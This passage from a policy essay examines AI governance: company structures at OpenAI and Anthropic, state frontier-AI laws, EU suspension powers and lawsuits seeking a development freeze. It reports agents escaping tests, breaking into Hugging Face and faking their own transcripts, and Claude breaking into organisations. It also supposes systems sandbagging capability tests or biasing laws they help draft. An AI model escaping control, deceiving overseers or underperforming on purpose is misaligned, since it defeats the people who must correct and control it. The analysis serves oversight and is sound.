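Kolt's larger objection would remain even if fines were lower. People sometimes change unjust laws by breaking them in public, as American civil rights protesters did, and reformers often need time to organise before the authorities stop them. A government that could detect every breach immediately could also choose to overlook breaches by its friends or by the company that supplied the system. Complete enforcement is therefore much easier to justify for tax and traffic rules, which apply to everyone and rarely silence anybody, than for laws on speech and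 protest.

### Rules about AI written by AI

An AI system that helps write laws may help write the ones that govern it. Kolt imagines an agent drafting lenient rules on cryptocurrency because they would make its own transactions easier. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is a mild example of AI helping to write its own rules. The document lists "several Claude models" among its authors, and the company says they often supplied the first draft.

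Companies have long lobbied for weaker rules on themselves, and governments have coped, though not always well. A lobbyist has to persuade officials who know whom she works for, but officials would probably treat an AI system that drafts laws as neutral. The system could be biased without officials or its developer knowing, and the bias could be as small as a definition that excludes the system's successor from a rule.

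The case for law-following AI is weaker if AI also shapes the law. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethical principles chosen by companies because elected legislators make laws and independent courts interpret them. If AI systems drafted the statutes and the judgments, a system could obey the law perfectly while people had little say in its content.

Legislators could require humans to draft the laws on AI, though drafting would be slower and the laws somewhat worse. But the drafters would still ask an AI system to explain the technology and summarise the evidence, and would probably use it to check their text for mistakes. Using systems from competing developers would help limit the effect of one company's bias, but not of an interest that all the systems shared, such as avoiding a shutdown. The best protection may be to settle the main rules early, while experts can still tell whom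 a draft favours.

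## Who controls the companies that build superintelligence

Even if legislators settled the main rules on AI early, a few companies would still make the first decisions about a superintelligent system. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, decide when a model is ready to test, use internally or sell. OpenAI and Anthropic have changed the usual company structure so that ordinary shareholders don't make the final decisions on these matters, and events in 2026 have tested both designs.

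### Why ordinary company law fits badly

The directors of an ordinary corporation work for the corporation and, through it, for its shareholders. This causes few problems at a bakery, because contracts, food law and competition protect most of the other people the bakery affects. But a frontier developer's largest decisions mostly affect people who have no contract with it.

The judgment-proof problem worsens the mismatch between shareholders' interests and the world's. Shareholders can lose no more than the developer is worth, so they may expect to gain from a release even when its risks to the world outweigh its benefits. The mismatch also applies to benefits, since a model that found a cure for a disease common in poor countries might save millions of lives but earn its developer almost nothing.

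Many shareholders own a slice of the whole economy through index funds, so they would bear some of the damage a company does elsewhere in the economy. Delaware law does not require directors to consider that. In 2024 the Court of Chancery dismissed a Meta shareholder's claim that the board should take account of diversified shareholders' other investments. Founders who want to put the public first need a different kind of company, because in 2010 the same court struck down a defence that Craigslist's founders had adopted to protect the site's public-service culture from eBay, a minority shareholder.

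### The public benefit corporation

Delaware has let companies incorporate as public benefit corporations since 2013. The directors of such a company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people it materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The Fletcher School at Tufts University points out that the board decides how much weight each gets.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance their financial interests with the public interest. They must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A hospital whose computers an AI system had wrecked could not sue on this ground. Shareholders also elect and remove the directors, and the company alone decides whether to release a system. The form protects a board that chooses caution but does little to make it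 do so. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, says it added a further layer of governance because the form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public.

### November 2023 at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, whose board later controlled a for-profit subsidiary that raised money from investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman was back within days. Several directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without the staff.

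*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School that compares the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman with a dispute at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried thinks OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed and the directors most concerned about safety left.

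Fried and Reiter found only three companies that have ever had such guardians, including Anthropic, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if its board had not acted. But OpenAI's case suggests that dismissing a chief executive is too drastic a power to use often. Delaying one release is much less disruptive, so guardians can do it without starting a revolt.

### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

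In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have fought the change in court. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This gives the public a representative, which a public benefit corporation alone does not.

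The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition critical of the change, notes that other shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order precautions, including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

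The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI sends disputes to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to losing its right to appoint directors, but this does not give the attorney general a veto. The Foundation's board may decide to give up the special shares that give the Foundation control, and the attorney general would have to go to court to stop it.

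### How the commitments have held up

The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally asked for a delay twice, had caused other delays by requesting more data, and had met no pushback. His testimony partly answers a criticism by Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

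The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the commitments. The public does not know whether the committee heard that agents had been escaping since May, or whether it had a say in restarting the tests on 7 July. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, has any staff of its own. Three of the report's five authors work for LASST, which sued OpenAI the same month, so they are not neutral, but OpenAI could refute the finding by naming any staff the committee has. The company says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

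Nine of the eleven members of the Foundation's board also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical assessment. Those nine owe one duty to the mission and another to a business with shareholders, and must keep track of which one they are exercising. The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed in September. Christiano can observe the company's board but cannot vote on it. He has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026).

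The Foundation also has money at stake. Its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It receives more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This incentive might make the Foundation slow to stop a profitable release.

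### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Five trustees, who choose their own successors, hold a single share in Anthropic that gives them no claim on its profits but lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. They cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

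The seven founders hold another special share through a company called Founder LLC. It gives them 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, although together they own only about 10% of Anthropic. Public investors share the other 49.9% of those votes (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*).

The Trust's majority is not secure. The Trust fills three of the seven seats, and other shareholders, led by the founders, fill three. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the appointment needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. In a dispute with the founders, the Trust could count on only three votes.

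It is also unclear who could abolish the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which its designers published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Fried, speaking before the listing, thought this made the Trust workable, because trustees who can lose their powers will not go too far. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the people the Trust is supposed to restrain hold most of the votes needed to defeat it. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, notes that the trust agreement is not public.

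Once most of the founders have left, their special share disappears and the Trust gains much more power. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

| | Public benefit corporation alone | OpenAI Group | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | Shareholders | The Foundation | The Trust fills three seats and nominates for a fourth; the founders' votes decide the other three |
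| Who can remove them | Shareholders | The Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders within a yearly limit | The Trust, for the directors it elects |
| Who can stop a release | The board | The board or the Foundation's safety committee | The board |
| Who can go to court over the mission | Larger shareholders | Larger shareholders and two attorneys general | Larger shareholders |

### The stock market's answer

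Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised more than $107 billion, including private placements, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less because of the company's public mission. The prospectus warned that the company's structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

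Investors bought anyway. They may have accepted that the mission would cost them money, or they may not expect it to cost much. The price is consistent with either explanation. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes expensive.

OpenAI may go public as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). If the 2025 terms lower its share price, Fried would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to relax them. The attorneys general would then have to decide whether to refuse one of the largest companies in their states.

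### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft included a provision that changed legal rights once AI reached a certain ability. Legislators may want to write similar provisions. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) explains that Microsoft could lose some of its rights if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from making the declaration.

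The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which AGI meant systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Accountants could measure those profits, but they are a poor guide to a system's ability because they also depend on competition. A mediocre system with a monopoly might pass the test when a brilliant one in a price war would not.

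The October 2025 restructuring let an independent panel of experts decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but reduced the consequences of that decision. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, according to Fortune (2025).

In April 2026 the companies removed the clause altogether. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, however far the technology advances. There is no panel, and OpenAI has no contractual duty to announce AGI. OpenAI had earlier reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, but the Foundation lost that right in the restructuring.

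Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Under the original clause, that opinion could have decided who owned the rights to extremely valuable technology. Both companies chose a date over a definition, which suggests the definition would have been hard to apply. Companies can agree to delete a threshold from a contract, but they could not do the same with a statute. Legislators would still need a test that could be applied before the ability caused harm, and someone with no stake in the result to judge it.

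### Whether to stop alone

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company. In the prospectus, Anthropic also makes AI that improves AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

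Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops, less careful ones will continue, and the careful one will lose income and influence it could have used to make AI safer. That may be true of any single company, but every developer can make the same argument about the others, so it gives no reason to expect any of them to stop. A promise that depends on all rivals agreeing first does little to restrain the company making it.

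On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called the company "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. The signers presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

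Six days later, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports that last point, since most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI never meant to release.

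### Agreeing to stop together

Developers that won't stop alone could agree to stop together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among rivals to delay products looks a lot like one. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule that barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

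Regulators have reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between developers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Developers might likewise describe an agreement as a safety measure when its main effect is to keep out newcomers or hold down safety spending.

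Some cooperation is much less risky. Companies may jointly ask a government for stricter rules, and sharing test results is easier to defend than agreeing on release dates. But cooperation faces obstacles besides the law. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models, but the deal fell through after reaching the contract stage. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, presents the failure as an example of a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape.

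A government could approve a joint pause in AI development. During the covid pandemic, American officials used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers cooperate under a supervised agreement, with protection from antitrust claims. A similar agreement could let AI companies pause together but forbid them to discuss prices. It would bind only the companies that joined, and foreign developers might stay out.

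### Keeping the strongest model

A developer that holds back its best model for safety reasons also keeps the model's advantages for itself. Suppose a model can do a job for $1 that saves a customer $100. If three developers sell similar models, competition pushes the price down and customers keep most of the gain. A developer far ahead of its rivals could instead use the model to enter its customers' businesses and keep the $100. It could also use the model for research, trading or lobbying, and outsiders might think the company was unusually good at these things without knowing that the model was responsible.

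Many of the safeguards concern the release of models. OpenAI's older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers models it uses internally, but the newer policy it wrote to comply with Californian and European law applies largely to models it deploys externally, according to Not For Private Gain. The Foundation's committee oversees development as well as deployment, so it could probably object to internal use. But its best-known power, to halt a release, does not help with models that OpenAI has no plans to release.

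Internal use would also weaken the kind of employee pressure that decided the 2023 crisis, when Altman returned because the company could not replace 770 people. A company whose AI system can do its employees' work has less reason to fear that they will leave, and if the system earns enough, the company also needs investors less. A board that dismissed a reckless chief executive could then more easily keep that person from returning. But a chief executive who controlled the system would have less to fear from everyone else, including staff who refused to take part in something dangerous.

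### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that an AI developer promise now to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous by historical standards. The share given away would rise in steps, like income tax bands, as profits grew relative to world output.

Under a schedule of that kind, with a world economy of $120 trillion a year, a company would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, or $120 billion. It would pay 1% of profits between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion, 20% of those between $1.2 trillion and $12 trillion, and 50% of any above that. A company with profits of $3 trillion would pay $10.8 billion at the 1% rate and $360 billion at the 20% rate, about 12% of its profits in total.

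The promise is cheap when a company makes it, because such profits are unlikely. If the chance of earning $3 trillion is 1%, the expected cost for that year is about $3.7 billion, and less in today's money if the year is far off. In return, the company may gain goodwill from staff, officials and the public. The low expected cost also helps directors justify the promise, since Delaware law lets a company make reasonable charitable gifts. Once a company is close to earning such profits, the promise costs far more and shareholders have a better case for objecting.

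That moment may not have passed. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. At 20 times earnings, that price implies profits of about $65 billion a year, too low for this schedule to charge anything. Shareholders would give up money only if profits rose far above that level.

Under the clause, a company that spends all its income on more computers would owe little because it would report little profit, even if it ended up owning much of the economy. Somebody also has to decide who receives the money, and a court would have to enforce the promise against a company that might by then have better lawyers or better AI than anyone else.

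OpenAI once had a stronger arrangement, which capped investors' profits and gave everything above the caps to the nonprofit. The restructuring replaced the nonprofit's right to those profits with a 26% stake and rights to further shares. On profits of $3 trillion, an undiluted 26% would be worth $780 billion, which is twice what the clause would yield but far less than the old caps might have yielded. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and 5% would be worth $150 billion on the same profits. OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies give the US government a 5% stake, but that would not directly benefit people in other countries.

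Shares have a practical advantage over the clause because a charity that already owns them does not have to sue the company for its money. But the charity also gets richer when the company takes risks, a conflict that OpenAI's Foundation already faces. The clause pays out only in the extreme case, so its beneficiaries would have much less reason to support an ordinary release.

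## What regulators can put in place now

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of their own safeguards and can weaken many of them. A legislature can impose rules that no company can amend, but it would have to write rules on superintelligence before anyone has seen such a system.

### Too early or too late

In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to most new technologies. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Britain regulated steam vehicles too early with the Locomotive Act of 1865, which held them to four miles an hour on country roads and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The United States was too late in regulating leaded petrol, which American public health experts objected to in the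 1920s but which was not fully removed from road fuel until 1996.

Superintelligence makes both halves of the dilemma worse. Victorian legislators could at least examine a steam engine, whereas regulators have no superintelligence to examine yet. If the shortest forecasts are right, only months may pass between the first clear evidence of danger and the point at which nobody can impose rules any more.

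In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think there is more time. They expect society to meet most harms gradually and correct them, as it did with cars. They also think drastic rules designed for superintelligence would cause harm. If only a few licensed companies could train advanced models, for example, everyone would depend on those models and suffer from the same flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

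A common argument is that some measures are worth having whether or not superintelligence arrives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reporting rule costs developers $100 million a year and prevents $120 million a year of ordinary damage, such as fraud and hacked websites. That rule is worthwhile even if AI never improves again. Another rule costs the same and prevents no ordinary damage, but would prevent $20 billion of harm in a year when a superintelligent system was operating. It is worthwhile only if the chance of such a year is above 0.5%. A freeze on all frontier development might cost $300 billion a year in lost benefits. To justify it, a $400 billion disaster would have to be 75% likely each year, and a $10 trillion one 3% likely. People who want a freeze are generally worried about even larger harms, such as human extinction.

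Disagreement about forecasts therefore matters very little for a reporting rule, though it matters a great deal for a freeze. In a November 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the AI Futures Project listed points they agreed on, including the value of transparency, audits and reporting, and governments' need to be able to follow what the industry is doing.

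The record so far suggests that weak laws can lead to stronger ones, though a critic who expects superintelligence soon might argue that they satisfy voters and use up the political will for more. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how California's governor vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York then passed a similar law with a shorter reporting deadline and a register of developers. Illinois added independent audits in July 2026.

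### Capability triggers

A capability trigger is a rule that takes effect when an AI system can do a specified task, such as carry out a cyberattack unaided or do an AI researcher's job. A legislature can agree on the rule now and leave it dormant until it is needed. OpenAI's head of global affairs has asked for mandatory national rules based on capability, according to Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026).

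The American laws in force or about to take effect use the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for a model's ability. They apply to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would do that many in about 12 days if nothing slowed it down. The heavier duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A business that only uses or builds on somebody else's model, like the bakery chain, has no duties under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The threshold in the EU's AI Act is ten times lower, at 10²⁵.

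Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer knows the figure before training starts and outsiders can estimate it from chips and electricity. But it is only loosely related to ability. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 8 × 10²⁶ calculations today will take 10²⁶ in three years, and after that a developer could train an equally capable model without the law applying. A small firm with no revenue could also avoid the heavier duties. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), acknowledges that models from smaller companies may eventually pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation.

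California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. It must also consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply. This requirement again favours definitions based on computing power, because nobody knows what a model can do until its developer has trained and tested it.

SB 53 uses capability thresholds that developers choose themselves. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. It may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that abandoned a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February, could therefore comply by posting the change and its reasons on its website.

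A superintelligent system could avoid restrictions triggered by test scores by doing badly on purpose. The EU's approach is somewhat sturdier. If a model's training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer has to show that it doesn't. Legislators could also use signs that are harder to fake, such as the share of a developer's own research that AI does. A system can't easily hide an ability that its developer relies on every day, though it could hide one that the developer has never asked it to use.

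### Incident reports

California, New York and Illinois have very similar laws on frontier AI developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), these laws amount to a national standard in practice because developers sell the same models in those states as everywhere else.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
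| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Developer must register | No | Yes, every two years | Yes, every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

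In California and Illinois the deadline is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines. The fines are small for these companies, since even the smallest large developer takes in $1 million in less than a day.

The definitions are a bigger weakness than the fines. California and Illinois count four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and the second is loss of control of a model. Both count only if someone dies or is hurt. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows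 a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face probably does not meet this definition. Nobody died, no one has suggested that it cost $1 billion, and the weights stayed where they were. The agents did fake parts of their own transcripts, so the fourth definition might apply, but OpenAI could dispute how much evidence of catastrophic risk the fakes provide. Even if it did apply, the reporting period starts only when the developer finds out. OpenAI says it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, so California's deadline would have been 3 August.

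A report would have been most useful in May, when agents first reached the internet. Legislators could get such early reports by requiring developers to disclose near misses. American pilots have had a similar scheme since 1976. They report to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty. Similar protection for AI developers would address the worry that companies that look for losses of control end up worse off than those that don't. It would also shield some careless companies, so legislators would have to exclude deliberate and repeated violations.

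Large developers in California must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. But OpenAI's agents went from a first attempt to get round a network block to a full attack in nine weeks. A superintelligent system might need only hours, and would be much better at hiding the attack from its developer. A regulator could ask for a live copy of the alarms from a developer's monitoring tools, but would need enough staff to read them. At OpenAI, these would have included the alarm that staff dismissed on 27 June.

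### Audits and whistleblowers

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, give it access to unredacted documents, and publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and auditor from having a financial stake in each other, and bars fees that depend on the findings.

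These rules resemble those for financial auditors and share their main flaw, since the company still chooses its auditor and can switch to a more agreeable one the next year. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, but does not have to decide whether the model is safe. These checks are still useful, because a company that ignores its own rules is probably careless in other ways. With a superintelligent system, the auditor would face the same problem as the directors, since much of its evidence would come from the system or from staff who relied on it. On the shortest forecasts, AI able to take over AI research would arrive before the first Illinois audit is due.

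Whistleblowers can report what a company leaves out of its documents. In California and Illinois, a frontier developer may not punish certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and show the complaints to directors every quarter unless a director is accused. In California, an employee who sues need only show that speaking up contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

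These protections apply only to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who found the same evidence while training a model would have to rely on general whistleblower law. The same appears to be true of all AI workers in New York, since none of the ten section headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions whistleblowers. Even so, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has appealed to AI workers to report dangerous conduct to her office, according to *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (Gurrieri, 2026).

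Whistleblowing costs little and would have been useful at any time in the last decade. In the long run it is weaker, because it depends on people knowing that something is wrong. A developer whose AI systems did most of its research might need only a few dozen staff, and perhaps none of them would understand enough to be alarmed.

### Registration and records

Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York from January 2027 without a current disclosure statement on file. Illinois has the same rule. The Illinois statement must name the developer's main owners and three people whom officials can contact. Officials in Illinois cannot refuse a complete statement on the grounds that they think a model is dangerous, so the rule is weaker than a licence requirement. A developer that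 never files owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

With any kind of AI, a register of developers helps victims find out whom to sue, but it contains little information about the agents themselves. Regulators would also need identifiers for the agents, like those derivatives traders already have, and records of what each agent did. American brokers already have to keep many of their records in a form that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and a legislature could extend that rule to the records of agents that move money or sign contracts.

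Nobody could read all of these records. If a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent and each takes ten actions a minute, that is 14.4 million actions a day. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each action could check 2,880 in eight hours, so the company would need 5,000 reviewers to check them all. If the agents did 100 unlawful things that day, one reviewer checking actions at random would have about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Another AI system could read everything, but it might share the first one's blind spots. The records would be most useful after something had gone wrong, when investigators knew roughly where to look. Even then, a superintelligent system could spread a plan over so many innocent-looking actions that investigators might not recognise it.

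### The power to suspend a model

None of the three state laws lets an official stop a model. California's vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. In the European Union, by contrast, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order developers to reduce a risk and, if that fails, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could therefore owe $600 million in Europe, compared with $3 million for a repeated violation in Illinois.

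The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' attacks on outside systems. In Anthropic's cases, which were less dramatic than OpenAI's, a testing partner had accidentally given Claude real internet access during a hacking exercise, and Claude broke into three organisations, mostly through weak passwords. Both companies replied on 24 November. Officially the Commission has only asked questions so far. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that it is planning formal proceedings as early as December, although it may wait until January.

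The companies can argue that the AI Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to sell. A Commission official has answered that the Act does not cover testing but does apply once a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

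Both positions have some support in the text. The research exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and agents loose on the internet were arguably in such conditions, though not on purpose. The Act also requires developers to reduce risks from developing their most powerful models as well as from selling them. But those duties apply to a developer that has put the model on the market, and it would be odd to treat an escape as doing so. The Commission's safest argument may be about the small part of the activity that came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had made available outside the company. A court may well have to settle the rest.

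For superintelligence, this dispute matters more than the size of the fines. A developer could keep its strongest system in an American data centre, use it for research and trading, and never sell it in Europe. Withdrawing products from the European market would not affect that system. The EU could extend the Act to internal use whose effects reach Europe, but it could enforce this only against companies with European income to lose. President Trump accuses the EU of targeting American firms, so the attempt might lead to costly retaliation.

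A regulator must also be willing to use its power to suspend an AI system. American officials grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, starting three days after its second fatal crash in March 2019. They could do this because airlines had other aircraft. If hospitals, banks and power companies all ran on one AI system, suspending it might do more immediate harm than leaving it on. EU law already requires banks to plan how they would stop using a critical IT supplier. Extending that duty to other essential services would protect them from ordinary outages and keep suspension possible. The duty wouldn't help with a system that has copied itself onto computers the regulator doesn't know about.

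### Asking a judge for a freeze

Some campaigners have gone to court instead of waiting for a regulator with these powers. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

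The suit rests on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition and lets plaintiffs rely on breaches of other laws and policies. The plaintiffs in this case argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, interfering with other people's computers and defying the state's policy on safe AI. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that they claim a loss of their own because they had to drop other work to deal with AI harms. LASST makes the same argument in its suit over Hugging Face.

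Much of the plaintiffs' best evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint cites a Securities and Exchange Commission filing from two days earlier, in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. A judge could accept all of this evidence and still refuse to freeze the industry. California courts may decline unfair-competition cases that would have them make economic policy in place of the legislature, and a freeze is a clear example. Even if the judge ordered one, developers outside the case, including foreign ones, would continue their work.

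The order would also be hard to apply. A new model may be better at chemistry and worse at law than the old one, and there is no agreed way to rank the two models. If an unreleased model can count as a company's best "current" model, the order would still let the company release it. The order might also block a new model that was more capable and safer than the old one.

Attorneys general have asked for narrower orders. In September Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and in October eight states sued to stop it from building self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports both cases. A judge can order outside oversight and check that it happens, but there is no accepted test for alignment with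 human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuits may have contributed to the pause, though the break-in alone would be reason enough.

### What the attorneys general want from Congress

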